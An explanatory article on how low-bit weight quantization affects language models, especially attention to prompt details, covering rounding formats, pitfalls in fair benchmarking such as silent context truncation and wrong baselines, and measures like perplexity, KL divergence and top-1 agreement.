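# Low-Bit Weight Quantization of Language Models and Its Effect on Attention to Prompt Details

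## What weight quantization does to a language model

Weight quantization shrinks a language model by storing its weights in fewer bits. Developers usually release models with 16 bits per weight. To run one on a single graphics card or a laptop, users can round the weights to 8, 4, 2 or even about 1 bit, which usually also makes the model produce text faster. Rounding loses information, and some abilities suffer before others. One suspicion is that heavy rounding first impairs a model's ability to pick up small details in its prompt, such as one odd line in a log or a single exception in a page of instructions. The evidence for this is mixed, and weighing it takes some knowledge of how rounding affects the model's arithmetic and what the misleading labels on quantized files mean.

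### Tokens, weights and attention

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In ngrok's *Quantization from the ground up*, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B gave "4" a probability of 92.3 percent and "5" 3.2 percent after the words "The answer to 2 + 2 is". The program that runs the model picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Quantization can change an answer only by changing these probabilities. Rounding to 8 bits lowered "4" to 92.0 percent, which makes no difference to the answer, but a shift of that size can reverse the order of two tokens that start out nearly equal.

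The model computes the probabilities through long chains of multiplication and addition. Weights are some of the multipliers in these chains. For example, an input of 2.0 times a weight of 0.5 gives 1.0, which goes to the next step. Training sets the weights, and a model has billions of them, arranged in large tables called tensors or matrices. Nearly all of them are in a stack of similar blocks. According to a Red Hat guide, each block has an attention part with four matrices (query, key, value and output) and a feed-forward part with three (gate, up and down). An embedding matrix before the stack turns tokens into lists of numbers, and another matrix after the stack turns lists of numbers into scores for the next token.

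Attention is the step in which a token draws on the tokens before it, so the model needs attention to use a detail from early in the prompt in its answer. For each token, the model multiplies the token's list of numbers by the query, key and value matrices to get three new lists, called the token's query, key and value. To score each token so far, it multiplies the current token's query by that token's key entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by a constant. Softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 become shares of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model then multiplies each token's value by its share and adds up the results. Every block runs many of these computations, called heads, side by side.

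The exponential makes the shares sensitive to errors in the scores. Lowering one token's score by 1 cuts its share, relative to each other token's, to about 37 percent of what it was. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the program keeps them in memory, in a store called the KV cache.

### Rounding a group of weights

Full precision means the format the developer released the weights in. For most models that is BF16, a 16-bit number format with a very wide range and about two significant figures. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different patterns, four bits allow 16, and two bits allow 4.

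Quantization replaces each weight w with a small whole number q, and keeps one scale s for a whole group of weights:

q = round(w / s), and on the way back, w ≈ s × q

The simplest way to choose the scale s is to divide the largest absolute value in the group by the largest whole number available. In the symmetric 4-bit scheme that ngrok works through, the whole numbers run from −7 to 7. If the largest absolute value in a group is 0.48, the scale is 0.48 / 7 = 0.0686. A weight of 0.31 in that group, divided by the scale, is 4.52, which rounds to 5. Multiplying 5 by 0.0686 gives a restored weight of 0.343.

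| Original weight | 4-bit number | 4-bit value | 2-bit number | 2-bit value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 5 | 0.343 | 1 | 0.48 |
| −0.12 | −2 | −0.137 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.069 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.48 | −7 | −0.48 | −1 | −0.48 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 3 | 0.206 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | −1 | −0.069 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 0.411 | 1 | 0.48 |

At 4 bits, most weights stay close to their original values. The largest error is 0.033, on the weight 0.31, and only the smallest weight becomes zero. At 8 bits, the scale would be 0.0038, and no weight would change by more than 0.002. At 2 bits, a symmetric scheme has only the values −1, 0 and 1, so the scale equals the largest weight. Any weight less than half that size becomes zero, which happens to five of the eight. The other three end up the same size, so the difference between 0.31 and 0.40 is lost.

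The rest of the model receives the weighted sum of the inputs. If all eight inputs are 1, this sum is 0.37 with the original weights, 0.34 with the 4-bit weights and 0.48 with the 2-bit weights. At 4 bits, errors of opposite sign partly cancel. At 2 bits, five of the weights are rounded to zero, so the inputs they multiply have no effect on the sum.

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation for rounding error. If the errors are spread evenly over a step of width Δ, their variance is Δ²/12. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step and quadruples the variance, so going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies the variance by about 256. The approximation assumes fine steps and no extreme values, so it is unreliable at 2 bits, where most weights in a group may round to zero.

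ngrok counted the weights of six open models and found almost all of them close to zero, with a small number of outliers far away. Suppose the last weight in the example were 4.0 instead of 0.40. The 4-bit scale for all eight weights becomes 4.0 / 7 = 0.571. Five of the other seven weights become zero, and 0.31 and −0.48 become 0.571 and −0.571. These seven weights lose about as much detail as they did under 2-bit rounding without the outlier. Quantization tools therefore divide weights into blocks, usually of 32 to 256, each with its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own block. Smaller blocks are more accurate, but every extra scale takes up space.

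Symmetric schemes also waste levels when the range of a group's weights is not centered on zero. Asymmetric formats store an offset as well as a scale, so they can spread the levels over the range the weights occupy. On ngrok's six example weights, which run from −0.89 to 0.16, the offset cut the average 4-bit error from 18 to 8.5 percent.

### How the common formats choose their levels

Many people run models on their own machines with llama.cpp, an open-source program, and its file format, GGUF. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes three families of GGUF formats. The oldest, with labels such as Q4_0 and Q8_0, give each block of 32 weights one scale, and Q4_1 adds an offset. K-quants, such as Q4_K_M, split each group of 256 weights into blocks of 32 with a scale each, and also round the scales to save space.

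I-quants, such as IQ2_XXS and IQ1_S, replace each small group of weights, usually 8, with the index of a pattern in a fixed list, rather than rounding weights one at a time. For a group of 8, an 8-bit index can select one of 256 patterns and uses one bit per weight. Levine and colleagues add that nobody has explicitly set out the reasoning behind the K-quant design, so its merits have to be measured.

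NF4, the 4-bit format introduced with the QLoRA fine-tuning method, places more of its 16 levels near zero, where most weights lie. The gap between levels is 0.08 to 0.09 of the largest weight next to zero and about 0.3 at the ends, compared with 0.14 throughout an even symmetric grid. NF4 therefore preserves differences between small weights better than an even grid does, but differences between large weights less well.

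GPTQ and AWQ keep the grid evenly spaced but change the weights before rounding them to it. Both first run sample text, called calibration data, through the model. GPTQ rounds a matrix one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each one so that the matrix's output on the sample text stays as close as possible to the original. According to documentation from the model developer Qwen, AWQ identifies important weights from the activations (the numbers flowing through the model) and rescales those weights to preserve them. It multiplies them by a factor greater than one before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor.

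llama.cpp has an equivalent, the importance matrix, which the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool marks as "highly recommended". A publisher of quantized files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, bartowski, in *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, computed one from 583 chunks of text, 369 of them from conversations with tool calls and reasoning. The choice of text decides which weights count as important, and it can inflate scores on tests drawn from similar text.

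### Why a "1-bit" file is not 1 bit throughout

Most quantized files use more than one format. Rounding some tensors damages the model far more than rounding others, so publishers give those tensors more bits. K-quant labels in llama.cpp refer to mixtures of formats unless the user asks for a pure file, and several of bartowski's files keep the embedding and output matrices at 8 bits regardless of the format used for the other tensors.

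Unsloth's *Run DeepSeek R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* (2025) shows how much it matters which weights are rounded most heavily. Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, cut the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek R1 from 720 GB to 131 GB. It put about 88 percent of the weights into a 1.58-bit format and left the attention matrices, the first three layers and the embedding and output matrices at 4 or 6 bits, with a few small parts at 32. This mixed file scored 6.9 out of 10 on Unsloth's test. When Unsloth rounded every layer to 1.58 bits, the file was almost the same size, but the model repeated phrases endlessly and scored 0. A larger uniform file, at 175 GB, scored 6.2. The test was a single prompt, a request for a Flappy Bird game, with three tries, so the difference between 6.9 and 6.2 means little, but the endless repetition from the uniform 1.58-bit file is stronger evidence.

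The average number of bits per weight, which is the file size in bits divided by the number of weights, is a better basis for comparison than the label. For the R1 file, it is about 1.6. An 88/12 split would give a higher average, so the high-precision share must be smaller than Unsloth's round figure suggests. For Llama 3.1 8B, llama.cpp's table lists an average of 2.00 bits for IQ1_S, although Debian's manual page for the same tool gives the format a nominal 1.56. Llama 3.1 8B is much smaller than R1, so its embedding and output matrices make up a larger share of the model, which raises the average. The same table lists 3.16 bits for Q2_K, 4.89 for Q4_K_M, and 8.50 for Q8_0, where the extra half bit is each weight's share of a 16-bit scale.

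Quantization can reasonably be called aggressive when it averages below 4 bits per weight, with 4 bits as the borderline case. By this definition, Q3_K_S is aggressive at 3.64 bits, but Q3_K_L is not, because it averages 4.30 bits despite its "3-bit" label. Published averages also need checking. Kurt lists Q3_K_S at roughly 3.44 bits, but the 77.23 percent reduction in file size measured in the same study works out to 3.64.

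Qwen3.8 27B, a current model, has about 27 billion weights. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał tested files of the following sizes. The averages come from comparing each file's size with that of the BF16 file.

| File label | Size | Average bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 (full precision) | 55 GB | 16 |
| Q8_0 | 29 GB | 8.5 |
| Q4_K_M | 17 GB | 5.0 |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 10.7 GB | 3.1 |
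| UD-IQ1_S | 6.2 GB | 1.8 |

The "2-bit" file in this list averages about 3 bits per weight, and the "1-bit" file averages nearly 2. The true average of the "1-bit" file is slightly higher, because Unsloth's smallest files omit an optional module that drafts several tokens ahead. Files with the same label can also differ in size. Unsloth's later UD-Q2_K_XL for the same model is 9.83 GB, and bartowski's Q4_K_M is 17.77 GB.

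### Rounding after training, during training, and elsewhere in the model

All the Qwen3.8 files above come from post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model's weights without training it further. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding in the training process. *A Dive into LLM Quantization* (2025) describes the usual method as briefly training a finished model further. The model computes its outputs with rounded weights, while the training program updates a high-precision copy of the weights. This moves the weights toward values that still work after rounding.

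Quantization-aware training can help a lot. Google released versions of its Gemma 3 models trained this way for the Q4_0 format. In Unsloth's measurements, the 12-billion-weight version scored 67.07 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge exam, compared with 67.15 percent at full precision. The 27-billion-weight version lost a little more, scoring 70.64 percent compared with 71.5. Two 4-bit files with the same label can therefore perform differently if one came from quantization-aware training and the other from plain rounding.

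Some developers go further and train in low precision from the start. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 in an 8-bit format, so 8 bits is full precision for those models, and the original R1 takes 720 GB instead of twice that. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in a 4-bit format, so the 4-bit version is the original. OpenAI has not disclosed how it produced those weights, but *A Dive into LLM Quantization* infers that it used quantization-aware training.

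A program can round a model's activations as well as its weights. In Red Hat's guide, W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Smaller weights mainly speed up text generation, because the processor must fetch the weights from memory again for each new token. Lower-precision activations mainly speed up reading the prompt, where calculation is the bottleneck. llama.cpp's figures for Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this. The Q4_K_M model generated 72 tokens per second, against 29 for the 16-bit model, but read the prompt slightly more slowly (822 against 923). GGUF quantization leaves activations in floating point, although Kurt notes that some routines convert them to 8 bits for a single operation.

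The precision of the KV cache is another separate choice. Migdał kept it at 16 bits for every Qwen3.8 file, which takes about 2.3 GB per 32,000 tokens of text. Unsloth's instructions for the 1.58-bit R1 set the cached keys to 4 bits. Someone who follows them and sees the model overlook part of a prompt cannot tell from that run whether the rounded weights or the rounded keys caused the error.

### The claim that 1.58 bits is the limit

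The figure 1.58 is the base-2 logarithm of 3, the number of bits needed to pick one of three values. The 2-bit column in the worked example is ternary because it uses only −1, 0 and 1. Zhang (2026) argues in *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* that 1.58 bits is the limiting precision for weight quantization.

Zhang proves that a deep enough network of attention and feed-forward parts with weights of more than 1 bit can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Zhang also constructs a function that no network with weights of only 0 and 1 can approximate. The function equals 1 where all inputs are 0 and falls to 0 away from there. The proof assumes that a 1-bit network outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0, so its error at that point is at least 1, however wide or deep it is.

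The constant offsets in Zhang's model weaken that last step, because an offset of 1 can raise the output at zero. The conclusion still holds for the feed-forward part with weights of 0 and 1. With no negative weights, the output can only rise or stay level as an input rises, so it cannot form a bump, which must rise and then fall. Zhang extends the result to weights of −1 and 1, where this simpler argument does not apply.

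The theorem's assumptions also differ from how real models work. Zhang leaves out the normalization steps between layers, allows enormous depth, and replaces softmax with ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The weights also lack the scales that real 1-bit formats use. Levine and colleagues describe the format of the Bonsai family of 1-bit models, in which every block of 128 weights has its own scale, so different blocks can have weights of different sizes.

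The positive half of the argument concerns what some ternary network could represent. It does not imply that rounding an existing model's weights to three values preserves what that model does. In Zhang's own experiments with quantization-aware training, the average score of an 8-billion-weight LLaMA model on eight common-sense tests fell from 68.3 percent at 4 bits to 61.6 at 3 bits and 51.7 at 2 bits, though all three bit widths are above the supposed limit of 1.58. Post-training rounding can do worse. The 6.2 GB Qwen3.8 file also averages more than 1.58 bits per weight, and it scored below random guessing in Migdał's test on graduate-level science questions.

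## Setting up a fair comparison

A quantized model can do badly on a test for reasons unrelated to rounding. The program that runs it may drop the start of the prompt, put the wrong markers around a question or stop an answer too early. These faults produce the same forgetful or careless answers that people expect from a model with too few bits, so a tester has to rule them out before blaming the rounding.

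### Find the true original

The baseline should be the model at full precision, which for Qwen3.8 27B is the BF16 file. However, according to collectgarbage's *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, a study of hosted models, Z.AI released GLM 5.2 in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and DeepSeek trained V4 Flash for FP4, the 4-bit equivalent.

OpenAI released gpt-oss with 4-bit weights, so a 16-bit copy is the wrong baseline for measuring the effect of rounding to 4 bits. Converting the weights to 16 bits makes the file roughly four times larger but doesn't change their values. Someone who mistakes the larger file for the original will find that the 4-bit version matches it, and may conclude that rounding to 4 bits does no harm. Someone could also overestimate the harm by testing a gpt-oss file in a different 4-bit format. Its weights have been rounded a second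 time, onto a different set of levels, so it can perform worse than the original at the same number of bits.

Sometimes the original model does not fit on the tester's machine. The publisher of *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, a 20.6 GB version for a 32 GB graphics card, reports only absolute scores because the 55.6 GB original is too big for that card. Without scores for the original, readers cannot tell how much the rounding affected performance. The baseline run needs a larger machine, which can be rented.

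### Reproduce a published score first

The next step is to run the original model on a public benchmark and check that its score matches the developer's figure. Unsloth at first failed to reproduce the MMLU scores of several models. Llama 3.1 8B should score about 68.2 percent, but incorrect implementations of the test can give 35 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions.

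Programs that run MMLU usually compare the probabilities the model gives to the tokens for A, B, C and D instead of asking it to write an answer, so they have to look up the right tokens. Llama's vocabulary has one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front. Unsloth measured 67.8 percent with a simple implementation and 68.2 percent when it counted both tokens. The wording of the prompt matters too. EleutherAI's widely used test program adds "The best answer is" to each question for Llama 3, to match the original Llama 3 benchmarks.

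Suppose a tester runs a 4-bit Llama through a faulty evaluation program, gets 34 percent, and compares it with the full-precision model's published 68.2 percent. Quantization seems to have halved the score. If the tester instead runs both models through the faulty program, both score about 35 percent, and such low scores can hide a real loss from quantization.

Even a correct set-up will not reproduce a score exactly, so the tester also needs to know how much results vary when the precision stays the same. Running the original model twice is a simple way to estimate this noise floor. vrfai, which publishes an FP8 version of Qwen3.8 27B, lists a noise floor beside each difference and attributes anything smaller to the inference pipeline. Its tests cover 13,046 documents in 10 tasks and exclude tasks graded by another language model, since the grader would add variation. vrfai also adjusts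 for having made 30 comparisons, because about one would otherwise look significant by chance.

### Keep the engine and settings the same

The engine is the program that runs the model, such as llama.cpp or vLLM. Desigeek's *benchmarking coding models* (2026) used one fixed version of vLLM for almost every run, so that differences in score would come from the models.

The engine version can change a model's behavior even when the weights are identical. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, described an open model that behaved differently from host to host. One host traced its problem to old versions of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how long a model thinks before it answers, so every request ran at medium effort. Someone comparing that host's model with a copy running at high effort could easily have mistaken it for a badly quantized model.

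The chat template is the set of markers that the program running the model puts around the system's instructions, the user's message and the model's reply. Chat models learn one template in training and can misbehave with another. In February 2026 Unsloth fixed template problems that affected tool calls in Qwen3.5. Until then, either the template or the quantization could have caused a quantized Qwen3.5 to fail at tool calls.

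The test's rules need the same care. Los Techies' *The Config That Changed Everything* (2026) compares coding models on a home machine. One model's score rose from 0 to 100 out of 100 after a change in the format for returning code edits. Several reasoning models ran out of time before writing any code. One of them was a 17 GB file on a card with 16 GB of memory, so part of it ran from slower main memory and it could not finish within 300 seconds. A time limit like that can favor the quantized model in a quantization test, because the original is more likely to exceed the card's memory.

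A tester can compare the two models using the same sampling settings, which control how the program picks each token, or using the best settings for each model. For example, Unsloth recommends a presence penalty of at least 1.5, which discourages the model from reusing tokens, for Qwen3.8 files smaller than UD-Q2_K_XL because they tend to loop. Using the same settings measures the effect of rounding, while using each model's best settings measures what a user can get from it. Either comparison is fair as long as the tester states which one it is.

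Weight precision and KV-cache precision need to be tested in separate runs, since lowering both at once makes it unclear which one caused an error. *Memory-Constrained Quantization Analysis of Qwen3-Coder-30B* (2026) varies them separately on a 32 GB card, with the context fixed at 128,000 tokens.

### Check that the whole prompt arrives

Of all the settings, context length (the number of tokens the program will accept) causes the problems that look most like poor attention. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, has had a very low default. Ollama's *FAQ* lists it as 2,048 tokens, and the documentation for the agent program OpenClaw mentions a more recent fallback of 4,096.

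FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation* explains that when a prompt exceeds the limit, Ollama drops the oldest messages, keeping system messages where it can, and runs the model on the rest without raising an error. It records the cut only in its debug log, which most users never turn on. The model then answers fluently but ignores something near the start of the conversation, which looks just like a loss of attention to detail.

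A forum user, lynx, had this problem with Qwen 2.5 Coder, which seemed to forget its system prompt after about 2,000 tokens. The coding program Aider reported a prompt of 16,836 tokens, well within a 32,768-token window, but only 2,048 tokens, about an eighth of the prompt, were reaching the model.

A widely shared figure for the damage done by 4-bit rounding also comes from Aider. In November 2024 its developer, Paul Gauthier, ran versions of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B through Aider's code-editing benchmark. *Quantization matters* (Willison, 2024) reports that the original BF16 weights and a 16-bit file in Ollama both scored 71.4 percent, while the Q4_K_M file in Ollama scored 53.4 percent.

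Three days after Willison's post, Aider (2024) released a version that raised the default context for Ollama models to 8k tokens. A benchmark prompt full of instructions and code could easily exceed 2,048 tokens, so truncation may explain part of the 18-point gap. But if both Ollama runs had the same short limit, truncation should also have lowered the 16-bit score, which matched the original model's. Perhaps the two runs had different limits, the 4-bit model wrote longer replies and exceeded the limit more often, or rounding the weights caused the drop. These three scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the 18-point gap is not a reliable estimate of how much Q4_K_M lowers the score.

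Testers can guard against truncated prompts by setting the context length explicitly for both models and checking that the engine processed as many prompt tokens as the prompt contains. This matters most when the original model runs on a hosted service with a long context and the quantized file runs at home on default settings, because the context limit then changes along with the precision.

### Record the exact file and test it on new text

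Files with the same label can differ in quality even without any difference in training. *Qwen3.8-27B*, a model card for an FP8 file, compares FP8 files made with and without an AWQ step before rounding. The measure is confident disagreement, the share of tokens where the original model was confident but the quantized model chose differently. Over 142,727 tokens, the AWQ step cut this share from 1.45 to 0.79 percent. For TelperionAI's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4 AWQ AutoRound*, a 4-bit file, changing only the rounding algorithm reduced it from 2.69 to 1.85 percent.

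Labels like "FP8" or "4-bit" are too vague to identify what someone tested. A useful record includes the publisher, file name, exact size and checksum, since publishers sometimes replace a file with a new one under the same name.

The calibration data can also bias a comparison. If it consists of Wikipedia articles, the quantized model matches the original more closely on Wikipedia than on code or conversation. Unsloth points out that most published measurements also use Wikipedia articles, so they overstate how well models calibrated on similar text work for other uses. Articles also lack the chat template's markers, which appear in every conversation with a chat model.

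A fair comparison uses test text unlike the calibration data. For its Qwen3.8 files, Unsloth collected 300 prompts that were not in its calibration data, from sources including coding, terminal and mathematics benchmarks, long documents and text in non-Latin scripts. The prompts may still resemble the calibration data, because Unsloth refined that data for agentic coding and chat, and some of the prompts come from agentic coding benchmarks. The test may therefore favor Unsloth's files over those of publishers who calibrate on general text. Unsloth also ran a check on unseen Wikipedia text and code. Its new method clearly beat its old one for small files but not for larger ones, so it kept the old method for the larger ones.

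### Same model, same memory or same cost

Even with the set-up controlled, the right baseline depends on the question. If the question is how much rounding harms a particular model, the baseline is that model at full precision, as in Migdał's tests of Qwen3.8 27B for Quesma. Someone with 11 GB of memory to spare can't run the 55 GB original, so their choice is between the 27-billion-weight model at about 3 bits and some other model with about 10 billion weights at 8 bits. Someone who pays a host by the token mostly wants to know what a correct answer costs.

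Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) studied the equal-memory question in *1-Bit Wonder*. Some earlier papers had reported little or no degradation from quantization-aware training at around 1 bit, while another had found serious damage below 6 bits. Maskey and colleagues attributed much of this disagreement to how the models were evaluated. Papers on both sides relied heavily on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, and gave little evidence of whether models could still do tasks. The work that found serious damage also left out techniques such as a separate scale for each block of weights.

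They then trained three models on the same mix of data, each taking about 7.8 GB: one with 4 billion weights at 16 bits, one with 12 billion at 4 bits and one with 31 billion at 1 bit. For the two low-bit models, they switched on rounding after the first 1,000 training steps. The scores on four of their twelve benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | 4 billion, 16-bit | 12 billion, 4-bit | 31 billion, 1-bit |
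|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| HumanEval Instruct (coding) | 26.2 | 36.0 | 42.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2 | 63.5 | 62.7 |

Both low-bit models beat the 16-bit model on all twelve benchmarks, and the 1-bit model beat the 4-bit model on nine. The exceptions were GSM8K, HellaSwag (a common-sense test) and IFEval. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions in its prompt, so it comes closest to measuring attention to detail, but the 4-bit model led by less than one point on it.

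Maskey and colleagues also fitted a formula for a model's effective size, where N is the number of weights and P the average number of bits per weight:

effective size = N × (1 − e^(−P/3.32))

Under the formula, whether rounding helps or hurts depends on the baseline. For a fixed number of weights, 4.25 bits per weight (4 plus the scales) preserves about 72 percent of the effective size, and 1.25 bits preserves only about 31 percent. For a fixed amount of memory, a 1.25-bit model can have 12.8 times as many weights as a 16-bit one, which gives it about 4 times the effective size. A 4.25-bit model has about 2.7 times the effective size of the 16-bit one.

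The formula gives the same ranking whatever constant the fit produces, because its curve flattens as P grows and the effective size per bit therefore falls steadily. The three trained models are better evidence.

That evidence covers only models trained with the rounding in place, so it does not show that rounding a finished 31-billion-weight model to 1 bit would beat a 12-billion-weight model at 4 bits. The larger model also takes much more computation to train on the same text. It ran more slowly too, generating 60.7 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 79.3 for the 4-bit model and 88.8 for the 16-bit one. The memory budget counts only weights, but a larger model usually needs a larger KV cache as well.

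To compare costs, the tester divides total spending by the number of problems solved. The price per token is a poor substitute because versions of the same model write answers of different lengths. primitive-ai, which publishes a mixed 4-bit and 8-bit Qwen3.8 27B, measured between 625 and 818 tokens per answer across the versions it compared. At the same token price, the version with the longest answers would cost 31 percent more per answer than the one with the shortest.

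### Hosted models mix precision with provider

Hosts have a strong reason to lower precision. In SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · GB300 NVL72 · Precision Comparison*, an Nvidia chip serving each user 129 tokens per second produced 26,805 tokens per second in total at FP4 and 5,487 at FP8. The cost per million tokens was $0.024 at FP4 and $0.12 at FP8. But a customer who compares an FP4 host with an FP8 host is also comparing the companies' engines, templates and default settings.

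The collectgarbage study tried to separate the two by using a second model, V4 Flash, as a control. Other companies had rounded GLM 5.2 from FP8 to FP4 after training, while V4 Flash was trained to work at FP4. If rounding was the cause, the FP4 copies of GLM 5.2 should differ from the developer's own service, and those of V4 Flash should not. For each model, the study compared the developer's service, labeled FP8 in both cases, with two outside FP4 hosts. Each host answered 30 hard mathematics problems three times, because answers can vary even with random sampling turned off.

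| Model and FP4 host | Listed output price, compared with the developer's | Cost per solved problem, compared with the developer's |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2, DeepInfra | 32% lower | 11% higher |
| GLM 5.2, Parasail | equal | 40% higher |
| V4 Flash, DeepInfra | 36% lower | 33% lower |
| V4 Flash, AtlasCloud | equal | 15% higher |

The two FP4 copies of GLM 5.2 solved 82 and 85 of their 90 attempts, against 88 for Z.AI's own service. Most of the extra cost at Parasail came from two answers that ran to the 65,536-token limit without reaching a result. They made up 27 percent of the Parasail bill, and without them the average cost per request was 1 percent above Z.AI's. One such answer caused AtlasCloud's 15 percent extra cost.

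Costs that depend on one or two answers are weak evidence. GLM 5.2 ran away five times in 180 attempts on the FP4 hosts and never in 90 on Z.AI's service, but the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of problems also favored Z.AI's service, because collectgarbage kept only problems that this service had already solved once. That removed any problem where the FP4 version might have done better. During this screening, Z.AI's FP8 service also ran away on 4 of 45 candidate problems.

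The evidence on answer length is stronger. Compared with the developer's own service, GLM 5.2's answers were about 6 percent longer at DeepInfra, which is unlikely to be chance, and about 7 percent longer at Parasail, where the result was borderline. V4 Flash's answers stayed within 3.5 percent of the developer's at both hosts. A statistical test on output samples also detected a difference between the text of the original GLM 5.2 and that of both FP4 copies, but detected none for V4 Flash. DeepInfra served both models, so a general fault in its set-up is unlikely to explain the results, though a fault specific to its GLM 5.2 service might.

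Hosts' reported figures can hide these costs. On both outside hosts of GLM 5.2, and on DeepInfra's V4 Flash, the reported reasoning token count covered only 57 to 68 percent of the reasoning text returned, although the billed total was accurate. A tester should therefore count tokens with the model's own tokenizer or use the billed total. Isolating the effect of precision would require the same host to serve both versions on the same engine, or the tester to run both on one machine.

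## Measuring how far the quantized model has moved from the original

Once both models run on the same text and the same engine, the tester can measure the difference between them. Some measures score each model separately against the right answers, while others compare the two models' outputs directly, without checking whether either is right. A quantized model can look unchanged on one measure and badly changed on another, so a claim that it is "nearly lossless" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

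### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text that already exists. The tester feeds the text to the model, notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and computes

perplexity = e^(−average of ln P(actual next token))

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

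Perplexity is an average, so gains on some words can cancel losses on others. Suppose that at two places in a text the original model gives one word a probability of 0.5 and another 0.4, and rounding swaps these probabilities. If the first word comes next in one place and the second in the other, the original's probabilities for the actual words are 0.5 and 0.4, and the quantized model's are 0.4 and 0.5. Both models have a perplexity of 2.24 on these two words, although the most likely word changed in both places.

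Real models behave much like this. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, plotted the change in log-probability for each token of a Wikipedia text and found roughly symmetric noise around zero. Such noise doesn't change perplexity, however strong it is, but the text the model writes gets worse as the noise grows. Perplexity does rise when the damage is heavy. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text, and perplexity rose only from 8.12 at Q8_0 to 8.35 at Q4_K, then jumped to 12.56 at Q2_K.

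### KL divergence, total variation and top-1 agreement

KL divergence compares the two models' full lists of next-token probabilities. With p for the original's probabilities and q for the quantized model's, the value at one position in the text is

KL = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The tester averages this over all positions. Identical models give 0, and there is no upper limit.

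Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others:

TV = ½ × Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) reports 1 − TV as the "expected acceptance rate". A rate of 0.99 means that if two models each pick tokens at random from their own probabilities, their picks could be coordinated to match 99 percent of the time.

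Top-1 agreement is simpler still. It is the share of positions at which both models have the same most likely token.

Two small examples with a three-token vocabulary show how these measures come apart.

| | Close call | Confident choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Quantized probabilities | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| KL divergence | 0.022 | 0.037 |
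| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Most likely token | changes | stays the same |

In the close call, the first token contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.1116, the second contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.0893, and the third contributes nothing. In the confident choice, the first token contributes 0.1060 and the other two contribute −0.0347 each. KL is larger for the confident choice, even though a program that always takes the most likely token would produce the same text there as before.

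The two cases differ in their margin, the gap in probability between the first choice and the runner-up, which is 0.1 in the close call and 0.85 in the confident choice. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves that the first choice can change only if total variation is at least half the margin. For the confident choice to change, total variation would have to reach 0.425, more than four times its actual value.

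The relationship is more regular over many positions. Felicio measured 802 altered copies of 19 open models, most of them rounded or pruned (pruning sets some weights to zero). The share of changed first choices (1 minus top-1 agreement) was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL grows roughly with the square of this share, so halving KL removes only about 30 percent of the changed choices. Quantization-aware training of Gemma 3 cut KL to between 29 and 57 percent of its level after plain rounding, but cut changed choices only to between 55 and 77 percent of theirs. A publisher who advertises the drop in KL therefore makes the reduction in changed choices sound larger than it is.

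KL figures from different reports are also hard to compare. For two copies of the same model on the same text, KL was higher for the less changed copy in 0.2 percent of Felicio's pairs. For copies of different models on different texts, this happened in 10.8 percent of pairs, compared with 1.3 percent for total variation. The errors come from averaging KL over tokens. In solutions to school mathematics problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few carry most of the divergence, while in encyclopedia text the divergence is spread more evenly, so equal averages correspond to different numbers of changed tokens.

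Very small KL values also need care because PyTorch's standard KL function is least reliable for the quantized models closest to the original, according to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026). In one test, its errors caused extra bits to go to the wrong layers, which raised the true KL of the resulting model by 9.8 percent. Small drops in top-1 agreement can be misleading too. With BF16 outputs, Felicio found an exact tie between the top two tokens at a median of 1.2 percent of positions, so a one-point drop may reflect only how ties are broken.

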